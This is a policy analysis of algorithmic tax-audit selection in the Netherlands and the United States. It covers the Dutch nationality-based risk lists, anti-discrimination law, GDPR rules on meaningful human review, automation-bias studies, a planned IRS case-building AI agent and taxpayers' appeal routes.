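The data protection authority gave the Tax Administration until 1 December 2025 to produce a plan for testing its tools, and the administration met the deadline. The plan, *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), covers 102 tools. Teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise are to examine the individual rules, each tool as a whole, and the work process around it. The work process matters because a fair rule can have unfair effects if staff check the same people repeatedly or if a flag triggers action in another system.

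The plan leaves out the customs service and the benefits department, which was responsible for the childcare scandal. It also offers no redress to people whom an unlawful tool has already selected, and sets aside no time or money to change tools that fail.

On 23 February 2026, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called the plan a solid basis in its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), but said that success would depend on carrying it out. The Tax Administration aimed to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks to citizens and small businesses by 31 December 2026 and to correct any faults afterward. The regulator warned that delay could lead to heavier enforcement.

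Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, which contains the regulator's more detailed comments, notes that the plan didn't always make clear why a tool had a high or low priority. This matters because only the high-priority tools have to be ready in 2026. The administration also didn't expect to finish updating its list of tools until the end of that year, so it might discover a risky tool just as the deadline arrived. The regulator asked for monthly reports and said it would pay special attention to the selection of vulnerable groups for extra checks.

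By the time of a parliamentary debate in September 2026, the schedule was under pressure. *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1* reports that the administration had submitted its first completed tests in July and was adding staff. It still intended to test all tools of high or very high priority in 2026. In total, it aimed to test 40 of the 102 tools that year and the rest by the end of 2027.

None of the tests completed by then had led to a change in a tool. The tools may have been sound and lacked only the paperwork, or staff may have been finding justifications for rules they already wanted to keep. The data protection authority requires a justification before a rule is used so that the justification shapes the rule. It plans to check every test completed in 2026, which should help show whether either explanation is right.

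On 11 November 2026 the data protection authority published a broader report on the Tax Administration, covering 2024 to mid-2026. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the administration failed on ten of the twelve points examined. Among other failings, it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. The government called the report sharp and clear in the letter presenting it to parliament, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). A spokesperson for the administration said getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

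### The Risk Analysis Model lists

The repair plan concerns tools now in use. Old selections made with the Risk Analysis Model (RAM) are harder to judge because most of the evidence is gone. Dutch tax officials could use RAM to extract lists of people, such as everyone with a certain nationality or address. The accounting firm KPMG investigated RAM and found that officials had kept poor records of what they did with the lists.

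In January 2026 State Secretary Eugène Heijnen reported to parliament on a follow-up inquiry by the Tax Administration. His letter, DG Belastingdienst's *Risico Analyse Model (RAM) bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), describes 14 surviving lists that officials had compiled partly by nationality. They contained 57,304 people:

- Ten lists concerned Bulgarians. Officials probably made them in 2013, during a public scandal over benefit fraud.
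- Two concerned Romanians and their vehicles, and served a police investigation into organized crime.
- Two concerned Afghans and Albanians. According to an interview with staff, officials made them only to test the system.

To find people who had lost money because of the lists, the inquiry checked the files of the 3,751 people whose income tax returns the administration had changed. It found a tax reason for selecting the return, such as a large deduction or a mismatch with other data, in all but 13 cases.

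The inquiry also covered 51 lists based on postcodes or addresses, containing about 1.12 million people. Investigators examined 20 of these lists more closely, partly because of signs such as low incomes or many foreign residents in the postcodes, and sampled 467 people. They found a tax-related or other objective reason in every case where the administration had departed from the person's return. If the sample was random, this result is still compatible with unexplained selections among up to about 0.6% of the people it represents.

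Heijnen's argument has four steps:

1. The effect to look for is financial loss from a discriminatory selection, because that is something the state can repair.
2. If the lists had regularly caused such losses, the files would contain many selections without a tax reason.
3. The files contain very few.
4. The lists therefore probably didn't lead to unequal treatment in the selection of tax returns, and there are no grounds for redress.

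He also conceded that the inquiry could not rule out a violation. Nobody had recorded in advance why the lists had to include nationality, so the administration could no longer show that its reasons were weighty enough or that its method was suitable and proportionate.

The data protection authority's reply, which DG Belastingdienst quotes at length, starts from a different idea of the harm:

1. Any use of personal data that distinguishes between people without objective justification is discriminatory.
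2. Putting people on a list because of their origin or postcode makes such a distinction, and so does asking them extra questions.
3. The existence of a reason, such as a police investigation, doesn't establish that the reason justified the list. The inquiry never examined this.
4. The absence of financial loss therefore can't show that the administration respected the right to equal treatment.

The data protection authority added that the inquiry covered less than 0.25% of the selections made in RAM, because investigators had found no others. If that share refers to the 65 lists based on nationality or postcode, officials made more than 26,000 selections in total. Nobody knows whether the surviving selections are typical of the rest.

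The second step of Heijnen's argument is its weakest. Suppose 1,000 returns exceed the threshold for a deduction, examiners have time for 100, and they begin with the people on a list of Bulgarians. Every file they open will contain a tax reason for the check, but the Bulgarians will have been much more likely to be checked. To detect this, investigators would have to compare people on the lists with others whose returns had the same features.

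The inquiry also began with returns that the administration had changed, so it left out anyone on a nationality list whose return an official checked and found correct. Unjustified selection is easiest to recognize as a harm in the case of these wrongly flagged taxpayers.

The one comparison with the wider population, in the benefits department, showed that people on the lists with links to Bulgaria had more often lost a benefit or ended up on a watch list than benefit recipients in general. The government suggested that general measures against fraud at the time, including the department's risk model, could explain this, and closed the inquiry. That may be correct, and people named in a fraud investigation may also have had more irregular claims. But the risk model used nationality as an indicator, so this explanation doesn't show that the department treated people with links to Bulgaria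 equally.

Heijnen replied that the government had promised parliament only this limited inquiry because a full one was no longer feasible. The administration had already used the same method to decide on compensation for other unjustified selections. Heijnen promised to take the data protection authority's points into account in future work. The government's internal auditors confirmed that investigators had followed their steps, but found that the manual part of the analysis relied on assumptions and informal rules. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights supported the approach within its narrow limits but declined to endorse the results.

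The data protection authority has the better argument on whether the lists were lawful, because the government accepts that it can't demonstrate a justification. If the lists were lawful anyway, a public body could protect itself by keeping no records. Some lists by nationality could still be lawful under the data protection authority's view. The two lists of Romanians might have been justified if the police had specific evidence about a particular group. The lists of Afghans and Albanians are harder to defend if they were only a test, since a random list would presumably have worked as well.

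The government's position on payment is easier to defend. A person can suffer discrimination without a calculable financial loss, and paying everyone on the lists would include many people whom officials never contacted.

By January 2026, a search of the administration's shared drives had found about 5,900 more RAM lists, which may provide more evidence, though staff were still checking the results. Heijnen said he would wait for the final count before deciding whether to investigate them.

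### Intent and unequal effect in US law

The IRS must respect the equal protection guarantee that US courts read into the Fifth Amendment. If an IRS rule openly used race or national origin, a court would apply strict scrutiny, which would require the agency to show that the rule served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. A taxpayer would not have to prove hostility, so a rule that raised the scores of people of Bulgarian origin would very probably fail.

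A neutral rule with unequal effects is much harder to challenge. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police had failed a written test far more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not violate the Constitution, because the applicants had to show a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the court added that officials must have chosen the rule at least partly because of its effect on the group, and that merely knowing about the effect is not enough.

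Under these rulings, the IRS's audits of EITC claimants are probably constitutional even if it audits Black claimants at about three times the rate of others. The software doesn't use race, and Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence of intent. The IRS acknowledged the gap in 2023, but continuing to use the system since then would not by itself prove that officials wanted the gap. Continued use could become evidence of intent if, for instance, officials rejected an equally good alternative for reasons connected with race.

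Civil rights statutes add little protection against discriminatory audit selection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal funding. It covers a state agency or a legal clinic that receives a federal grant, but not the federal government's own tax audits. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination, also covers programs that federal agencies run themselves. A taxpayer whom the IRS repeatedly audited because of medical expenses might therefore have a statutory argument that a Black EITC claimant lacks.

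US law recognizes unequal effect as a form of discrimination, called disparate impact, in some areas, above all employment and housing. In a typical case, the claimant shows that a neutral practice harms one group more, the defendant shows that the practice is necessary, and the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The US test resembles the European one for indirect discrimination, but no statute clearly applies the US test to race in IRS audits.

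If it did apply, the IRS could point out that many EITC claims are wrong and that mail audits are cheap. Claimants could reply that, in the simulation by Elzayn and colleagues, removing six features narrowed the racial gap with little loss of accuracy. That would be a serious argument that the present gap is unnecessary, although the IRS could answer that its system differs from the simulated one.

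In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and started the repeal of regulations that relied on this form of liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. The federal employment and housing statutes remain in force, and private claimants can still bring claims under them.

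This retreat did not take away any right taxpayers had to challenge an audit, because they had never had a clear disparate-impact claim against the IRS. It may affect the agency more. Much of the pressure to study racial gaps in audits came from President Biden's order on racial equity, which Trump revoked in January 2025. GAO's latest notes on the IRS's progress date from the same month. The timing suggests that the revocation may have slowed the work, but the IRS was also losing staff, and it later agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

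Even someone with a good claim would have trouble bringing it. The Tax Court decides whether the tax bill is right, and it generally does not examine why the IRS chose the return unless there is substantial evidence of unconstitutional conduct. Taxpayers can rarely get such evidence because the selection rules are confidential.

The Dutch dispute over lists might also end differently in an American court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that those whose files the bureau never sent to anyone could not sue for damages, because they had suffered no concrete harm. That case concerned inaccurate credit files, and courts can recognize unequal treatment by the state as an injury in itself. But an American whose name was on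 an unused tax list would still face the objection that being listed had not harmed them.

### The IRS's missing risk assessments

Because lawsuits over unequal effects are unlikely, the IRS's internal checks on its tools matter more. Federal policy requires agencies to assess the impact of high-impact AI, which includes tools that influence who is audited. These assessments are the closest American counterpart to the justifications that the Dutch data protection authority demands, but they give taxpayers no right to equal treatment.

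In a report dated September 28, 2026, the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined the records for five IRS uses of AI. Bracken reports that one had documents describing how staff had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents. IRS managers said their staff had done the checks but had not prioritized recording them or setting standard procedures. Cohn reported the same day that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses.

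The inspector general warned that without written procedures the agency's AI could produce inaccurate, biased or unreliable results. Five cases are too few to describe hundreds of tools, though, and a missing document doesn't prove that a tool is biased. The IRS said it had since adopted standard procedures for checking data, and promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI already in use.

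## What human review must do to protect people

Tax authorities often respond to concerns about their selection tools by saying that a person makes the decision. Executive Gov (2025) quotes an IRS official who said that staff use AI's results to make decisions and that the AI doesn't make them directly. Salesforce, which supplies AI agents to the IRS, said in Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) that the agents are not allowed to make final decisions or pay out money. Money describes a GAO diagram of AI-assisted selection in which a human review comes between the risk score and the decision to audit.

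Set out as an argument, the defense runs:

1. The tool only proposes returns to check.
2. A person decides before anything serious happens to the taxpayer.
3. That person notices when the tool is wrong.
4. The tool's errors therefore don't reach the taxpayer.

The conclusion is too strong even if its premises are true. Suppose an examiner reads the father's documents and accepts that his daughter lived with him. The father has still waited months for his refund and spent days collecting letters. At best, a reviewer at that stage prevents the tool's error from affecting his tax bill.

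The premise that tools only propose returns for audit holds for some IRS programs, but not for the Dependent Database, which selects returns automatically. Whether the other two premises hold depends on when a person gets involved and what that person can see.

### Four points at which a person may act

| What the person does | Information available | Harm the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
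| Chooses the selection criteria | Past results, research and the law | Mistaken flags for whole groups |
| Decides whether to open an audit | The return, the score and other records | The audit itself |
| Judges the evidence | The taxpayer's reply and documents | A wrong tax bill or a lost credit |
| Reviews a complaint | The file and any new evidence | A permanent loss |

In the earlier invented example, an authority audited 2,000 people. Of these, 600 had filed correctly, but 200 of the 600 never replied. If an examiner judges the evidence without error but acts only on replies, the 400 who replied keep their money and the other 200 lose by default. All 600 still go through an audit, which only better criteria or a decision not to open their cases could have prevented.

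Even a careful official often can't tell which returns are correct when deciding whether to open an audit. The father's return doesn't show where his daughter slept. If the child support registry lists her as living with her mother, a sensible official might well ask him for proof, just as the software does. Human review at this stage helps most when the file already contains an answer, such as a claim for the same child that was accepted the year before.

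The people involved at each stage may know little about each other's work. IRS officials told GAO that the employees who examine selected returns do not help write the Dependent Database's rules or plan the audits. This separation stops an examiner from designing a rule to target a particular person, but it also means that an examiner who repeatedly sees a rule fail cannot change it.

### A mail audit with no examiner

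For many low-income taxpayers, the IRS reaches a decision without anyone judging the case. The agency's staff manual describes the software that runs most of its mail audits, Automated Correspondence Exam. According to the current version, IRS's *4.19.20 Automated Correspondence Exam (ACE) Processing Overview* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, the software removes the need for an examiner "entirely on no-reply cases". An audit of an EITC claim can proceed like this:

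1. Each week the software receives the returns that the Dependent Database has picked for checks before the refund goes out. It opens a case for each one, and the taxpayer gets a letter asking for proof.
2. If no reply arrives, the software recalculates the tax and produces a second letter, with a report of the proposed changes. The taxpayer usually has 30 or 45 days to answer.
3. If there is still no reply, the software orders a statutory notice of deficiency, the formal notice that lets the taxpayer take the case to court.
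4. The software waits a further 105 days, or 165 in some cases, and then prepares the form that closes the audit.

People handle parts of this process, but none of them has to ask whether the child lived with the taxpayer. A coordinator or clerk runs the closing program. If the post office returns the formal notice and staff can't find a new address, an employee enters a code to record that, and the case stays in the automated group until it closes by default.

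The software diverts cases that meet certain conditions to staff, and the IRS keeps those conditions confidential. Examiners must then correct the file or check the report before the case continues. Managers review samples of cases for accuracy and speed, and staff check weekly lists of cases with problems that could stop the automated process. In July 2025, however, the IRS dropped a separate requirement for weekly reviews of the system.

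When a taxpayer replies, staff take the case out of the automated group and give it to an examiner. According to IRS's *4.19.13 General Case Development and Resolution* (2026), the examiner's job includes obtaining information and explaining what the taxpayer owes. If the examiner is not satisfied and the audit stays open, the case usually goes back to the software, which resumes the countdown.

The IRS defends this design as suited to the simple issues it checks by mail. In 2018 it told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that staff must phone the taxpayer when documents sent after an audit report are insufficient. That gives people who reply a chance to correct the problem, but it doesn't help taxpayers whose letters went to an old address. *How did we get here*, an article on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing, argues that an audit without a response fails even when it brings in money, because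 neither side learns what it got wrong.

In fiscal year 2025, 64% of audited people with incomes under $50,000 did not respond. Some of those cases will have gone to staff for other reasons, so the share that no examiner judged was probably lower. Even so, a large part of this group faces serious consequences before any person makes a decision. So do many people who reply, because the IRS has usually frozen their credit before an examiner reads anything they send.

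### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision about them based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similarly significant degree. A decision is solely automated when no human has a real part in it. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behavior.

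An authority can't avoid the article simply by having an official act on the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan.

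The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because only the bank would count as having made a decision.

The same reasoning could apply to a tax office where officials open an audit whenever a score exceeds 80, without adding any judgment of their own. But the court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much, and a tax score falls under Article 22 only if its consequences are serious enough. A long freeze on a refund might qualify, but a request for a receipt probably wouldn't.

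A country can permit such decisions by law if the law protects people's rights and interests, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring tax evasion as a possible purpose. Dutch law contains a general exception for automated decisions, but not for those based on profiling. The country's data protection authority explained the result for tax returns in its August 2025 guidance:

| Situation | Effect of Article 22 |
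|---|---|
| An official properly checks a flagged return before the tax bill is set | Doesn't apply |
| A flag leads only to a light, routine check | Normally doesn't apply |
| Software accepts a return as filed, without profiling | Applies, but the Dutch exception can permit it with suitable safeguards |
| A person's risk profile automatically goes to other offices, with significant effects | Applies, and no Dutch exception permits it |

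Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that agencies do not need a specific law to select cases automatically for a person to assess, provided several conditions are met. The Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch lower house, published questions to the government from a member concerned about allowing risk profiling without specific legislation. The government has since promised research into whether a specific law would protect people better. Such a law could, for instance, set limits in advance instead of leaving each agency to decide whether its own human review is good enough.

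The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal policy requires agencies to have human oversight and trained operators for high-impact AI, but it doesn't give taxpayers a right to a human decision.

### When human intervention is meaningful

For the Dutch authority, human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, and not the computer's, determines the consequences. Its guidance of August 2025 sets three tests:

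- *Information.* The official has all the relevant data, including anything the taxpayer can add, and can take individual circumstances into account.
- *Competence.* The official has the training to make the decision and understands, at least in outline, how the tool produced the flag and how a human judgment affects the result.
- *Freedom and time.* The official can disagree with the tool, does so when necessary, and is not prevented by time pressure or a confusing system.

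If an official fails one of these tests, the decision may count as fully automated even though their name is on the file. The authority also says that human intervention after the decision isn't enough to make profiling acceptable, so a good complaints office can't make up for a lack of human review before the decision.

The Dutch Tax Administration prefers to speak of a meaningful human "contribution" to a decision. That term suits an organization in which software and staff share the work, but it sets a lower standard for human involvement. For example, an official who enters a taxpayer's new address contributes to the case without deciding anything.

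In the authority's survey of selection tools, the administration reported human involvement for over three-quarters. Nearly 15% had none, and for a few the administration didn't know. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had not assessed the quality of this involvement and told the administration to do so. The share of tools with human involvement doesn't measure protection, because such tools may still fail the tests. Tools without it are not necessarily unlawful, since their results may not significantly affect anyone. In its response, the Belastingdienst listed as one of the regulator's three serious concerns that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate it.

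Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a June letter from the interior ministry, gives a more favorable picture of Dutch agencies in general. It describes a study in which agencies said that an employee always deals with a selected file before any decision with legal effects. The ministry infers that this intervention is always meaningful, but an employee can handle every file and still have too little time or information to disagree with the tool. The ministry also warns that the study was too limited to generalize from, and the researchers suspected that agencies had not recognized all the risk-selection tools they use.

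### Do officials correct bad advice?

Researchers have tested the assumption that a reviewer will notice the tool's mistakes, though seldom in tax offices. One common worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong.

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegations and could look at the family's records, so they could check the score against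 other information.

An experiment in a Wisconsin county also supports human judgment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1,900 criminal cases. The court received an algorithm's risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of them. The assessments did not make cash bail decisions significantly more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would generally have made the decisions worse.

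The only experiment here on tax audits compared officials' selections with a tool's and did not have officials review the tool's selections. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a transparent risk score chose the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that the audits chosen by the score uncovered 89% less evasion. Inspectors were also 18 percentage points less likely to carry out those audits, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for their own cases. The result may not apply to the IRS, which has far better data.

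Other results are much less favorable. The European Commission's research center asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that people followed both kinds of advice equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

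Reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree with a tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied US judges who overruled an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Letting officials overrule an audit selection tool therefore helps taxpayers only if the officials make better decisions than the tool in those cases.

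In the study closest to the Dutch tax office's case, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. In one of the earlier experiments, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them alert to discrimination. Officials may still miss errors, since people can defer too much to human experts as well.

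*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments, helps to explain the disagreement. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

For tax audits, this suggests that what a reviewer knows matters more than having a reviewer at all. Like the hotline staff who had heard the call, an examiner who reads a school letter and a lease has information that the selection tool lacked. An official who sees only the tool's data and score has less to add, and may replace a fair prediction with a hunch.

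### A high score without reasons

Suppose an official opens a file and sees the tax return, a score of 92 out of 100, and two buttons marked "audit" and "release". The screen doesn't explain the score. The official has 60 files to clear that day, with seven and a half minutes for each, and must write a justification to release a file but not to audit it.

This review fails the Dutch information test if the official can't see the records behind the score, such as an old entry in a child support registry. It probably fails the competence test too, because an official who doesn't know the reasons for a score can't recognize the kind of case the tool tends to get wrong. The workload and the extra justification both discourage the official from disagreeing with the score. If nearly every high score leads to an audit, the official is in much the same position as the bank in the SCHUFA case.

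Reasons alone would not be enough. A reason such as "Child's address doesn't match registry" is useful only if the official knows that the registry is often out of date and can check it. A clear but misleading reason could even make the official more confident in a wrong flag.

The rate at which reviewers overrule a tool gives a rough idea of how much they protect people. If 30 of every 100 flags fall on correct returns and reviewers release two, at least 28 compliant people still face an audit. This doesn't prove that the reviewers are careless, since a return that looks doubtful can turn out to be correct. A better test would be to add files with known answers to the queue, including some with a high score and clear evidence that the return is right. If reviewers send most of these correct returns for audit, they are following the score rather than the evidence.

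### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight than the GDPR, but they appear not to cover most tax selection tools. Under the Act, high-risk AI systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output and disregard or reverse it. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties closely resemble the Dutch tests.

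The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only in areas the law expressly lists, as the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer in answer to a question about AI agents. Ordinary tax audits are not listed. Law enforcement is listed, but the act's preamble says that systems meant for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems. The rules could still cover a tool that profiles suspects in criminal tax investigations, or one that assesses who qualifies for essential public benefits, which is a listed use. A model like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal might therefore be high-risk, while a similar model for income tax deductions would not be.

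Many older tools may not count as AI under the act, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. That may exclude most of the Dutch Tax Administration's tools, few of which used machine learning. The Dutch interior ministry warns in its guide to classifying systems, *Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen*, that the boundary is not settled. The ministry is helping to develop a Dutch standard for testing profiling algorithms that fall outside the act. For most taxpayers in Europe, the right to a meaningful human decision still comes from the GDPR.

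### An AI agent that builds the case

The IRS's pilot of an AI agent for possible fraud cases would change what human reviewers see. Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS's return integrity and compliance services, told Bracken in November 2026 that the agent would organize the correspondence and read the pages the taxpayer sends. He said the agent should "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and hand it to an employee who is ready to decide. People would still make the judgments. Clifford did not say when the agent would be introduced, but said the IRS would extend it to other areas if it succeeded.

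This proposal has advantages. Examiners are scarce after the IRS's staff losses, and many taxpayers wait months for an audit to end. An agent that sorts 40 pages in a minute could shorten that wait. It could also find a helpful document on page 37 that a tired examiner would miss.

The IRS plan puts an AI agent at the one point in a mail audit where the taxpayer's answer now brings in a person. *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a commentary by the researcher Kerry Thornhill published by Contestability, points out that the public account leaves open whether the employee will receive the taxpayer's original pages or only a summary of them. In Thornhill's hypothetical example, a woman sends a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The summary mentions only that she provided address documents, and the employee keeps the hold on her return.

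If employees see only the summary, the arrangement fails the Dutch information test. They might be well trained and free to disagree, but they couldn't notice a document that the summary leaves out. If they can open the originals, the number of omissions they find depends on how often they do so. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 replies and omits a decisive document from 2% of its summaries, which affects 200 people. If employees read the originals in one case out of ten, chosen at random, they would find about 20 of the omissions and miss 180.

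A summary that "builds a case" may collect evidence for fraud more thoroughly than evidence against it, and the employee would read it already knowing that another model had flagged the return. The IRS could reduce this risk by having the agent list every document it received, link each statement to its source page, and give the taxpayer's best explanation next to the suspicion. It could also require employees to read the original reply before they refuse a refund. The agent would then save time mainly on claims the IRS accepts.

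Employees would also need to know what kinds of mistakes the agent makes. GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS planned to use more AI but had not identified the skills its staff would need to support it, or made a plan to fill the gaps. The pilot could reveal some of the agent's mistakes if the IRS has a second group of examiners decide the same cases from the original documents, without the agent's summary, and then compares the results.

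## Explanation, appeal and compensation

If human review fails to catch a mistake, the taxpayer has to seek a remedy afterward, and the remedy depends on the complaint. Suppose the IRS refuses the father's credit although his daughter lived with him all year. He could complain about three things:

- *The tax bill is wrong.* He was entitled to the credit.
- *The selection was wrong.* The IRS picked his return because of an outdated custody record, or because its tool flags fathers like him too often.
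- *The audit caused a loss.* He missed work to collect letters and paid late fees on his rent.

| Complaint | Main remedies in the United States | Main remedies in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| The tax bill is wrong | Administrative appeal, Tax Court, request to reopen the audit | Objection to the tax inspector, then the tax courts |
| The selection was wrong | Almost none | Request for personal data, complaint to the data protection authority and, in exceptional cases, cancellation of the correction |
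| The audit caused a loss | Interest on the late refund, some legal costs | Claim for damages, or a special compensation scheme |

If the IRS accepts the father's letters and releases his refund, the tax bill is right and a court has nothing left to decide. People who successfully defend a correct return therefore usually have no case, even though they are the people most clearly selected by mistake.

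### The American appeal route

An EITC claimant in a mail audit can go through five stages:

1. *Reply.* The father has 30 days to answer the first letter. If an examiner accepts his proof, the audit ends.
2. *Administrative appeal.* If the IRS proposes to refuse the credit, he can ask for a conference with its Independent Office of Appeals, usually within 30 days. A short written request is enough if the amount is $25,000 or less. Appeals officers can settle a case by weighing each side's chances in court, which examiners cannot do.
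3. *Notice of deficiency.* If he and the IRS still disagree, or he has not replied, the IRS sends this formal notice. He then has 90 days to petition the Tax Court, or 150 if he is outside the country.
4. *Tax Court.* Filing costs $60, which the court can waive, and he doesn't have to pay the disputed tax first. For disputes of up to $50,000 a year he can choose a simpler procedure, but neither side can appeal the result.
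5. *Audit reconsideration.* If the audit has closed against him, he can ask the IRS to reopen it and look at new evidence.

The Tax Court can correct mistakes that an examiner working by mail can't. The grandmother in the earlier example had no documents to prove that her grandson lived with her, but a judge can hear her and a neighbor testify under oath and decide whether to believe them. Many cases settle in Appeals before trial, because the IRS usually sends them there after the taxpayer files a petition.

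Few low-income taxpayers dispute the result of an audit. People with incomes under $25,000 dispute less than 2% of the tax that examiners recommend, partly because some of their claims were wrong and partly because many never answer the first letter.

Having a representative seems to help. A Taxpayer Advocate Service study from 2007 found that people with a representative in an EITC audit were nearly twice as likely to keep the credit as people without one. Part of the difference may arise because people with strong claims are more willing to look for help and advisers turn away hopeless cases. But advisers also know what an examiner will accept when the usual document doesn't exist, such as a signed letter from a clinic instead of a lease. Since very few low-income taxpayers have professional help during an audit, even a modest real effect would justify more funding for free tax clinics.

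A taxpayer who wins can recover reasonable legal fees only if the IRS can't show that its position was substantially justified. The taxpayer can't recover fees for answering the first letter or compensation for their own time. Congress allows people to sue for damages over unlawful tax collection but has created no similar claim for a mistaken audit. If someone is about to lose their home because their refund is frozen, the Taxpayer Advocate Service can press the IRS to act faster, which may help more than compensation later.

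### Appeals for people who never reply

Most low-income people whom the IRS audits never respond, so an appeal system that waits for them to act does little to help them. A notice of deficiency is valid if the IRS mails it to the taxpayer's last known address, even if it never arrives. The taxpayer has 90 days from the date of mailing to petition the Tax Court, and federal courts have disagreed about whether a judge can ever excuse a late petition.

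People who owe tax but never received the notice of deficiency can still contest the tax at a hearing before the IRS seizes their property. But someone whose refund the IRS has kept may owe nothing. In that case there is no hearing, because the IRS has nothing to collect.

The IRS offers audit reconsideration to people who moved and missed its letters, among others. In a 2004 study, the Taxpayer Advocate Service found that 43% of people who asked for reconsideration of an EITC audit received more of the credit, and that those people recovered nearly all of what they had originally claimed. The figures are old, and people who ask are more likely than others to have a good claim. But the figures still show that the IRS had refused many valid credits in audits it considered finished.

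The taxpayer cannot appeal to a court if the IRS refuses to reopen the audit. They can instead file a formal refund claim, generally within three years of filing the return, and then sue in another federal court, but few people will do that over a $3,500 credit.

In the earlier invented example, 200 compliant people lost by default. If one in ten of them later asks for reconsideration and 80% of those succeed, 16 people get their money and 184 do not. Making the appeals office fairer or quicker would barely change this. The IRS would help more by reopening some cases itself, such as those where the post office returned the letter or where the IRS accepted a claim for the same child at the same address a year later.

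### Secret selection rules

Taxpayers can contest a bill without knowing why the authority chose them for audit, but they need that information to contest the selection itself, and authorities rarely give it. US law does not require the IRS to disclose its selection standards if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for thresholds. Suppose an authority checks every medical deduction above €3,000. If it publishes the figure, people who invent medical bills will claim €2,990. Even individual explanations can reveal the threshold, because a tax preparer with 500 clients could compare the letters they receive and see where the checks begin.

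But secrecy also covers facts that nobody could exploit. Learning that the child support registry places his daughter with her mother would not help the father cheat, but he would know which document to send and that he should ask the registry to correct its entry. Employees who know that the authority compares their returns with their employers' data also have more reason to report their wages honestly.

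Privacy is another reason to withhold some facts. If a father learns that another adult has claimed the same child, he may be able to guess who, and the registry may contain the address of a mother who is hiding from him. An authority can often solve this by describing the child's recorded residence to him in general terms, without giving the address.

People can struggle to find out even whether their names are on a list. On 30 September 2026, the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, ruled in the case of two citizens who had asked whether they were on the Tax Administration's "blacklists". The finance minister must decide again, partly because he had not searched the administration's "data vault" and other restricted digital storage (Raad van State, *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek en ook datakluis doorzoeken*, 2026).

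### The 2025 ruling on explanations

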